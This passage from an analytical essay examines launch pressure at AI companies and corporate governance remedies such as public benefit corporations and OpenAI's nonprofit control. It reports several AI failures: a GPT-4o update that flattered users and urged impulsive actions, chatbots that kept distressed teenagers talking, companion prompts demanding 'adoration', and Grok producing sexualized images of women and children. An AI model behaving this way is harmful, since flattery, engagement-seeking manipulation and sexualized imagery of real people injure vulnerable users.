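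None of these rules does everything the homework chatbot's crisis check does. The 2022 rule, as the Raines understand it, would have stopped the friendly chatter with a reply such as "I can't answer that", but wouldn't necessarily have given the girl a crisis line number. The later rules would have given her the number but kept the conversation going. It isn't obvious which is safer, since a teenager who gets a flat refusal may not turn to anyone else.

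The Raines' strongest point concerns the instruction never to quit the conversation. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, as OpenAI has acknowledged, this instruction kept distressed users in long conversations, where ChatGPT was least reliable.

As evidence of motive, the Raines point out that OpenAI issued the 2024 rules five days before it launched GPT-4o. That timing fits their theory, but it would also fit if OpenAI had been rewriting all of its rules for a new model. The Raines also cite the rise in Adam's use from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. The February rules, his worsening distress, or both could have caused that increase. Internal messages about the rewrite would be much better evidence than either fact.

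The Raines also observe that ChatGPT firmly refused to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse. The launch calculation would predict this difference. Publishers can detect copying and afford to sue, so the company bears much of the cost of that harm, while a family may never learn what a chatbot told their child. But OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason, and refusing to copy out a book is far simpler than responding well to a suicidal teenager.

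### The update that flattered users

The best evidence about a single launch decision comes from OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as capable of "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and explains how it came to be released.

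OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new score and several other changes weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the update's sycophancy before launch. The update did well on the company's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. But some of the expert testers who tried the update by hand reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The safety tests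 that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the test results against the testers' impressions and launched because of the "positive signals from the users", a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes some of those signals, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users who got this version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but doesn't mention daily returns, so that detail depends on the employees, though it fits the company's admission well.

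In both accounts, the pressure came from usage figures, and neither describes a deadline or a rival's launch. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers neglect what nobody measures. The OpenAI case is more awkward because people who enjoy flattery have a reason to return, so the flaw itself may have raised daily use and looked like an improvement to a manager who checked only that figure.

OpenAI then quickly fixed the model's obvious flattery. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, two days after completing the release, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This is the best argument for launching early and fixing later. That approach worked here because users noticed the flattery at once and mocked it in public.

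A milder form of the same flaw lasted much longer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. It didn't release a less flattering default model until GPT-5 in August. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't have affected him, but GG was already in use.

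During those months OpenAI had no good way to count the users it was harming. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if it had seriously affected one user in 10,000, that would have been 50,000 people. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count can't show how many would have had a crisis anyway.

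OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied the link between heavy use and well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm. Either way, rising engagement is poor evidence that a product is good for its users.

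After the failed update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the A/B results looked good, but the commercial pressure continued. Four employees said that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all staff and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

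Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually set February 13, 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, despite protests from the model's most attached users. The decision can't have cost the company much, since only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters investigation into an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document defined acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots and allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". For children under thirteen, it prohibited only some sexual descriptions. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

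Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, which makes it stronger evidence than an anonymous account. The company removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised rules, so outsiders couldn't check what replaced the deleted passages.

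It is harder to believe that something was a mistake when several departments approved it, and Meta had also been warned. US Senator Markey wrote to the company in 2023 about the threats that chatbots posed to minors, and complained in a later letter that it had disregarded him.

Emails from early 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots, show that its own staff also objected. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the emails for a lawsuit against Meta, and they became public in January 2026. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes them. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that making romantic chatbots with underage personas for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use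 of the companions. In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off. The managers in charge of AI had refused, saying this was the decision of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

The evidence about Zuckerberg himself is second-hand, since the filing contains no messages he wrote. According to a summary of a February meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and favored "general principles of choice and non-censorship". According to another employee's message, which Meta cites in its defense, he wanted to keep explicit conversations away from at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". In January 2026, Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers until it had built a new version.

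The emails Reuters describes don't mention a competitor or a launch date, and the only motive they record for Zuckerberg is that he preferred fewer restrictions. So although they are good evidence that Meta overruled its safety staff, they do little to show that launch pressure was the reason.

Meta's refusal of parental controls is surprising if companies drop the least visible safeguards first, because parental controls are easy to see. They won customers for the homework company, but parents don't usually choose their teenager's social media app, so an off switch for Meta's chatbots would have attracted few new customers and removed some existing users.

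### Grok and sexualized images

Outsiders measured both the harm Grok caused and some of the growth that came with it, because the chatbot posted its images publicly. Users could ask Grok's account on X, the social network xAI owns, to alter photographs. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared pictures that Grok had made, including one of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many came from requests to undress women and children in real photographs.

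Two organizations estimated how many of the images were sexual. The New York Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and had people check a selection. It conservatively estimated that 1.8 million, or 41% of all the images, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualized, which implies about three million in total. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children, and its definition included people in swimwear.

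The same sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true figure could be from about 18,500 to 27,500 by chance alone, before allowing for any classification mistakes. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement doesn't contradict the estimate, since an image can sexualize a child without showing nudity.

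*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymous. Two people said that Musk used meetings in 2025 to promote "user active seconds", a new measure of how long people spent talking with Grok. xAI had told staff to skip sexual material when labeling training data, but it relaxed that practice by the summer. Source code from Grok's website, which the reporters verified, instructed one companion character to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and act jealous. Another character's instructions were to offer a fun question or a random story when a conversation stalled.

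Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. They also knew that the site's existing protection would miss these images, because X finds child abuse images mostly by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which wouldn't include newly generated images. X added the editing tools for all users in December anyway. xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. But its main job was to prevent dangers such as cyberweapons, so its size is better evidence about the company's general priorities than about this failure.

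Grok became more popular as the scandal grew. Its app's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than over the same days in December, and it entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store. X's head of product said, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. Some of the growth may have come from news coverage or improvements to Grok, so these figures don't measure how much the images contributed. But the company would not have seen a problem in its main metrics, because they were rising.

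X first fixed the part of the problem that journalists could count, as the economics of verification would predict. On January 8, it restricted image creation to users who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later, it stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. xAI and X didn't answer either newspaper's questions, so there is no detailed company account to compare with the former employees' version.

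### Testing time and late safety reports

Single cases can't show whether safety testing is getting shorter in general. The main evidence on this is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety tests from months to days, summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds, from the same report, that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called this "reckless", and some researchers at OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

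The single week of testing for GPT-4o in May 2024 fits this decline, but the comparison with GPT-4 is less exact than it looks. GPT-4 was a new model, while many later releases were revisions. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, a pace it couldn't have kept up with six months of testing for each one. The amount of testing done in a week can also vary widely. The preparedness team had rehearsed for several weeks before its tests of GPT-4o, and automated tests can cover in hours what once took people much longer.

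More testing time might not have stopped the flattering update either. Expert testers noticed the problem in the time they had, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no rule that let the testers' doubts block the launch. What tests cover and whether bad results can stop a release probably matter more than how long testing takes.

Outsiders can date safety reports more easily than tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT‑4o, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), is dated August 8, which was 87 days after the model's launch. People were therefore using the model for almost three months before they could read the full report. The delay doesn't mean the tests were late, since the preparedness team had finished its work before the release.

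European Union law requires X, as a very large platform, to assess the risks of its services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. The European Commission's investigation has not yet settled that question. In Britain, Ofcom is investigating whether X carried out proper risk assessments under British law (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and still listed the case as open in October 2026.

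OpenAI published its report voluntarily, while X was legally required to report, so a legal requirement doesn't guarantee a complete report. Two cases are too few to show how often reports are late or omit something important.

### Selected documents and invisible delays

All of this evidence was selected by people with a point to make. The Raines chose which parts of OpenAI's rules to put at the front of their complaint. New Mexico's attorney general chose which emails to quote, and Meta responded by quoting the ones that suited it. OpenAI decided how much to disclose about the update that made its model flatter users, and left out the data on users returning daily. Former employees who speak to journalists may be unhappier than those who don't. A court can reduce this problem by making each side hand over its documents and having witnesses questioned under oath, but the lawyers still decide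 which documents to show.

Cases also become public mainly because something went wrong. When a company delays a launch and avoids a harm, no victim can sue and newspapers usually have nothing to report. OpenAI's decision to hold back multimedia features from GPT-4o is a rare exception, known only because a spokesperson mentioned it while answering criticism.

Suppose safety staff at the homework company ask to delay five launches. Managers agree to the first four delays but refuse the fifth, and the fifth product harms a child. The public learns only about the launch where managers overruled safety staff. A company that refused all five requests and was lucky four times would produce the same news story, although it is far more reckless. To tell the two companies apart, an outsider would need a list of every delay staff requested and what managers decided.

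## What does the law require of a public benefit corporation?

Staff at OpenAI, Meta and X raised concerns before the failures described above, and their managers went ahead anyway. Directors can overrule managers, but in an ordinary company the directors' legal duty is to the stockholders. The first proposed remedy, the public benefit corporation (PBC), changes that duty. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and a stated public benefit.

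Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Both are incorporated under the law of Delaware, which created the form in 2013, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The rules for PBCs are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Otherwise, a PBC follows the same corporate law as any other Delaware company.

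### The ordinary duty to stockholders

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximize its long-term value for stockholders. They may consider customers or the public only as a means to that end, as Cook (2026) explains in the July ruling in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

This still leaves directors room to spend on safety. The homework company's directors could approve the $5 million crisis check by arguing that a scandal would cost more later. Courts rarely second-guess such predictions. Unless the directors have a conflict of interest or are selling control of the company, a stockholder who accuses them of carelessness normally has to show gross negligence, which in corporate law is close to recklessness. The decision would be harder to defend if the directors admitted that the check would cost stockholders a net $3 million even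 in the long run, and approved it for the girl's sake.

The duty is narrowest when a board sells control of the company, because it must then seek the best price for stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter (now X) as an example in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Musk's offer was so far above the company's value as estimated by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person "to police the public square".

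The example is slightly too strong, since the best-price rule applies to boards that have decided to sell, and other boards generally have more freedom to refuse a bid. But once Twitter was for sale, its directors couldn't have accepted a lower bid on the grounds that they trusted the bidder more. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have done so, but they could also have sold to Musk at the higher price.

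### A duty to balance, without weights

Every PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the document that creates the company. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, religious, scientific or of almost any other kind. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies quotes Anthropic's stated purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term ...".

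Section 365 then requires directors to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". Suppose the homework company becomes a PBC whose stated benefit is better mathematics education. A crisis check would not improve mathematics education, but the directors would still have to consider the girl's safety because the company's chatbot materially affects her.

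They decide how much her safety counts. The check costs $5 million, saves the company $2 million and spares other people $18 million of harm. If the directors treat a dollar of other people's losses as equal to w dollars of the company's own, they should build the check when

2 + 18w > 5

which means when w is more than one sixth. Directors who count other people's losses at 20 cents on the dollar will build the check, and directors who count them at 10 cents won't. The six-week launch delay has the same threshold, because waiting costs the company $16 million on balance and spares other people $96 million. A board that cares only about profit sets w at zero, while a board that cares equally about everyone sets it at one. The statute doesn't specify any value. It permits directors to sacrifice profit but doesn't require them to. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule for safety decisions in its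 agreements with two attorneys general, but that rule isn't part of the PBC statute.

Section 365 also protects directors from lawsuits over the balance they strike. Directors meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook reads the last condition as a ban on waste, which a decision violates only if the company gets nothing at all in return for what it gives up. On that reading, an early launch that brings in revenue would easily meet the condition.

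Owning stock in the PBC doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director with $50 million of the homework company's stock could therefore vote to drop the check and still count as disinterested, as long as the same holding wouldn't create a conflict in an ordinary company. Many charters also protect directors from paying damages unless they acted in bad faith or disloyally. Under section 365, a director without a conflict doesn't lose that protection by failing to meet the balancing requirement, unless the charter provides otherwise.

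### The first court ruling

For thirteen years, no Delaware court ruled directly on these duties. The first case was about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to comply with the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders, which already owned about 25% of its stock, offered $20 million if they could convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into stock at a low price. The conversion would raise their share to nearly 85% and leave the other stockholders with about 15%. Holders of more than half the stock asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Investors who owned nearly 30% of the company sued.

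Cook dismissed the case. He held that PBC directors don't have to seek the best price in a sale of control, because that aim would conflict with their duty to balance. He also held that section 365 protected the committee. The investors had conceded that its members were disinterested. To show that the members were uninformed, the investors needed facts about all three interests that directors must balance, but their complaint covered only the search for a better deal. They later argued that the committee hadn't balanced anything, but Cook replied that they offered no facts to support this and could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing.

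He left open the possibility that when a PBC's directors sell control, a court might still examine whether they balanced the three interests reasonably, a tougher test than the one in section 365. He added that these investors' claim would almost certainly have failed under that test too.

Since the people suing wanted more money for themselves, the case doesn't show how a court would treat stockholders who accuse a board of neglecting the public. It does suggest that such stockholders would struggle, because they would need evidence of what the directors knew and discussed. After the ruling, the law firm Akerman advised PBCs to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. If the homework company's minutes noted a discussion of teenagers' safety, a stockholder would have great difficulty proving that the directors had ignored it, even if they gave it very little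 weight.

A month after the ruling, Latsonas (2026) complained in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts still hadn't defined what the balance requires. He is right, because Cook could dismiss the case without deciding how much any interest should count.

### Who can sue

A PBC's directors owe members of the public no legal duty based on the company's stated benefit or the harm it does them. The girl's parents therefore couldn't sue the homework company's directors for badly balancing profit against other interests. They could sue the company over a dangerous product, as the Raines sued OpenAI, but they could do that whatever its legal form.

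Under Section 367, only stockholders with a large enough stake, alone or as a group, can bring that claim. They will often bring it as a derivative suit, which stockholders file on the company's behalf against its own directors. The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million on the day they sue. The $2 million threshold is the lower of the two for listed companies worth more than $100 million.

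Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). At that value, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion. But because Anthropic is listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or 24,097 shares at $83 each.

| Company | Listed? | Value of the company | Smallest stake that can sue |
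|---|---|---|---|
| A small PBC (invented) | Yes | $60 million | $1.2 million (2%) |
| Anthropic at its offering price | Yes | $1.5 trillion | $2 million (24,097 shares) |
| The same company if it were unlisted | No | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion (2%) |
| OpenAI Group at the valuation it is seeking | No | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion (2%) |

Listing Anthropic's shares therefore made the minimum stake needed to sue 15,000 times smaller. A hundred employees with $20,000 of stock each could now sue together. OpenAI's shares are still unlisted, so few of its shareholders can qualify alone. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, according to Latsonas, so both could sue. Employees and smaller investors would have to pool billions of dollars of stock until the company lists its shares.

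Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum stake to bring a derivative suit, according to a law casebook on the platform H2O. In this respect, it is harder to hold a PBC's directors to their public purpose than to hold an ordinary company's directors to profit. PBC stockholders must also meet the usual conditions for derivative suits, including having owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision. A campaigner therefore couldn't wait for a reckless launch and then buy 24,097 shares to challenge it.

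Lack of motive is a bigger obstacle to suing than money. A stockholder who forces the homework company to build the crisis check lowers the value of her own shares, and any damages in a derivative suit go to the company. The families who would benefit from the check can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement. A charity or a group of worried employees might buy shares in order to sue, but most large investors own shares to earn a return.

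Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could intervene. The PBC statute may not allow this, since section 367 bars "any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs own enough stock. She has firmer authority over nonprofits, which helps with OpenAI because it has a nonprofit parent, but not with a PBC that lacks one.

### The report to stockholders

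At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit and the people it affects. Section 366 requires four things:

- the objectives that the board has set
- the standards it has adopted to measure progress
- factual information based on those standards
- an assessment of how well the company has done.

The board therefore chooses the goals, picks the measures and assesses the result. The homework company could report how many students improved at algebra and how many saw a crisis line number, but leave out how many cries for help its check missed. A purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity makes such selective reporting easier. An AI company could argue that delaying a launch serves humanity because it makes the product safer, or that launching early does because the revenue pays for safety research. MPower's purpose is to help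 international students attend American colleges, so a reader could at least count how many it helped.

Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide for companies, says that the law requires no audit or outside verification of the statement, though many mature PBCs publish their reports voluntarily. A Delaware PBC can commit itself in its charter or bylaws to publish the statement, issue it more often or have a third party certify its work. Without such a commitment, it can share the statement only with its stockholders, so a parent choosing a chatbot may never see it.

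Benefit corporations, the equivalent form in many other states, have stricter reporting rules, but an early study found that most companies didn't follow them. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) looked for reports from every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. These states required a yearly report, which companies had to post on their websites or give to anyone who asked. Of the 123 companies, 100 were still active in July 2014, and only eight had a report. Murray had expected 30% to 60% to comply. Twenty-two had no website and didn't answer his messages, but leaving them out raises the rate only to about 10%.

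Most of these were probably small, young companies, and one told Murray that it was still "in pilot mode without revenue", apparently unaware that it still had to report. Anthropic and OpenAI have many lawyers and are much less likely to forget a deadline, so the study is better evidence about enforcement than about whether they would comply. Few states set a specific penalty for failing to report, and customers had no right to sue even when a company admitted that it had no report. The study would be hard to repeat in Delaware, because a company whose report isn't on its website may have sent it only to stockholders.

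People often confuse this legal form with the B Corp certificate, which is issued by a private nonprofit called B Lab. B Lab assesses companies against its own standard and charges an annual fee, which in 2015 ranged from $500 to more than $50,000, depending on revenue. A PBC doesn't need the certificate, and the certificate alone doesn't change what directors owe to stockholders. B Lab campaigned for benefit corporation laws but considered Delaware's reporting rules too loose, according to Murray.

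### The case for the form

Defenders of the form answer that it is meant to protect directors who already want to act well, not to force directors to do so. Simmerman and colleagues, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, conclude from Cook's ruling that a PBC board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it acts on good information, without a conflict of interest and for a rational purpose. The directors of the homework company could openly approve a six-week delay at a net cost of $16 million, without pretending that it will pay for itself. Anthropic's board could likewise reject a takeover by a buyer it considered reckless, even at a very high price.

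This protection is valuable in a sale, where an ordinary board has the least freedom. It matters less when a board is deciding whether to delay a launch, because ordinary directors can usually justify a delay as good for the company in the long run. It also doesn't make directors want to delay. Stockholders elect the directors of most PBCs and can replace a board that sacrifices too much profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given another body power over the choice of directors, which the PBC statute doesn't require.

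The other argument is that a public commitment changes expectations. A PBC must identify itself as one in its charter, on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting, so investors would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know. Staff who want more testing can also point to a purpose the company has legally adopted. The Meta employees who pushed for parental controls had no comparable purpose to cite.

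A commitment of this kind can also mislead the public. Greg Curtis, who runs Patagonia's nonprofit shareholder, the Holdfast Collective, told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely", with a company carrying on as usual while the public believes it is doing good. Patagonia is one of the best-known PBCs, so Curtis isn't hostile to the form in general. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell quoted by Ortutay, says the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

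Companies can strengthen the commitment themselves. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* compares the charters of all 19 PBCs that are or were publicly traded, excluding blank-check companies, with those of similar ordinary companies. Some PBCs added several provisions to reinforce their public purpose, some added none, and most fell in between. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to add such provisions. The study attributes some weak charters to inexperienced lawyers and advises regulators not to tighten the rules yet. That advice is more persuasive for an eyewear company than for an AI developer whose mistakes could harm millions of people before its charter improves.

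### Leaving the form

A PBC can also give up that status. Delaware used to have special rules for changes of status. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), an archived version of the law, lists a section on the votes and appraisal rights that applied to certain charter amendments and mergers. (Appraisal rights let stockholders who object to a change have a court value their shares and receive that amount in cash.) The current section 363 covers only mergers with nonprofits. A company can now become a PBC or stop being one through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board must generally propose and a majority of the voting stock must approve.

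Such a change can attract little notice, as it did at Musk's company xAI. The company registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's on paper, since xAI had to have an outsider assess its impact every year and publish a report, as The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes. In May 2024, xAI amended its charter again and gave up the status.

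xAI did not publicly announce the change. When it sued OpenAI that November, it described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it did so again as late as May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records, so for more than a year anyone who trusted xAI because of its legal status was relying on a commitment that no longer existed.

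xAI dropped the status about 19 months before Grok began posting sexualized images by the million, but there is no evidence that keeping it would have prevented them. Its directors would have had to consider the women and children in the photographs, but those women and children couldn't have sued to enforce that duty.

Anthropic would find it harder to give up its public benefit status unnoticed. As a listed company, it would have to put the amendment to its stockholders at a publicly announced meeting. It would also have to notify its trust. The public would learn of the plan in time to object, but only stockholders could vote.

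## How has nonprofit control worked at OpenAI?

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI Group, and one of the Foundation's committees can stop the company from releasing a model. The Foundation has held these powers in their present form since October 2025. Under an earlier form of nonprofit control, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, but he returned to the job within five days.

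### A cap on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit kept control, and investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit above that limit would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and her returns were capped at 100 times her investment, or $1 billion. If her stake earned $1.4 billion, the nonprofit would receive the $400 million above the cap, but if it earned $300 million, she would keep all of it.

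The profit cap did little to relieve the pressure to launch early. Until the investor's returns reached $1 billion, she bore the full loss if a delay reduced the value of her stake, as she would in any other company. The cap would have changed her interests only after OpenAI had become one of the most profitable investments in history. The cap was mainly a promise about who would own the wealth from very powerful AI.

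### The board against Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to quit, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes the crisis as an example of growing tension between commercial pressure and safety. That may be right, but the board publicly complained about Altman's candor. It didn't point to any unsafe launch, so the episode is weak evidence of how the board would have handled one.

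The board's dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 is evidence of the limits of legal power. The board had a clear right to dismiss him, but it had no way to stop the staff from leaving, and without them the nonprofit would have had little left to control. The Foundation's power over directors today has the same weakness.

### What changed in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary PBC and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. OpenAI dropped part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a revised version on October 28. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, known here as the restructuring agreements.

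Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the proposal and the outcome. The group is a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, but its comparison draws on the agreements and OpenAI's corporate filings.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
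| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the company | Nothing beyond a minority stockholder's rights | Choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who gets profits above the cap? | The nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| How much of the company does the nonprofit own? | About 2% | About 9% to 19% | 26%, and possibly more later |

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old caps would have let investors take $2 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old structure, but would now receive $260 billion from its 26%. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $8 trillion before and would receive $2.6 trillion now. The new structure is therefore better for the public if OpenAI has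 ordinary success, but much worse if it has the extraordinary success that the cap was meant for. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the real calculation, because the company hasn't disclosed its latest caps.

The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to reach about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the Foundation towards speed when it should be cautious.

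### The Foundation's powers

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the main source for the present design. Delaware obtained very similar terms. The Foundation's special shares, called Class N stock, give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell itself.

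The Foundation's 26% of the stock determines its share of the company's value, but its Class N stock lets it choose the whole board. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it wrote that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" because it kept only 26%.

Other stockholders' one way to push back is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining stock, which they couldn't reach without Microsoft's 27% stake. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

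The agreements are also easier to enforce than the general PBC duty, which only stockholders with large enough stakes can sue over. California's attorney general can bring a dispute over its agreement to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up control of the company. A family harmed by a chatbot still can't enforce any of this, but a public official can act on the family's behalf.

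### A separate rule for safety

The most unusual concession is in the California Attorney General's agreement, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission in safety and security matters. They must disregard stockholders' financial interests and all others. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The ordinary PBC duty applies to all other decisions.

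Suppose the homework company were deciding under this rule whether to delay its new version for six weeks. The delay would reduce its profit by $40 million and users' benefit by $30 million, but prevent $120 million of expected harm. An ordinary PBC board could give the lost profit as much weight as it liked. Under OpenAI's rule, directors would have to compare only the $120 million of harm prevented with the $30 million of benefit lost, so they would delay the release.

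In practice, directors can still take money into account by arguing that the mission needs a successful company, because revenue pays for safety research and a less careful rival might otherwise take the lead. That argument is sometimes true, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether directors believe it or are using it to justify a profitable decision.

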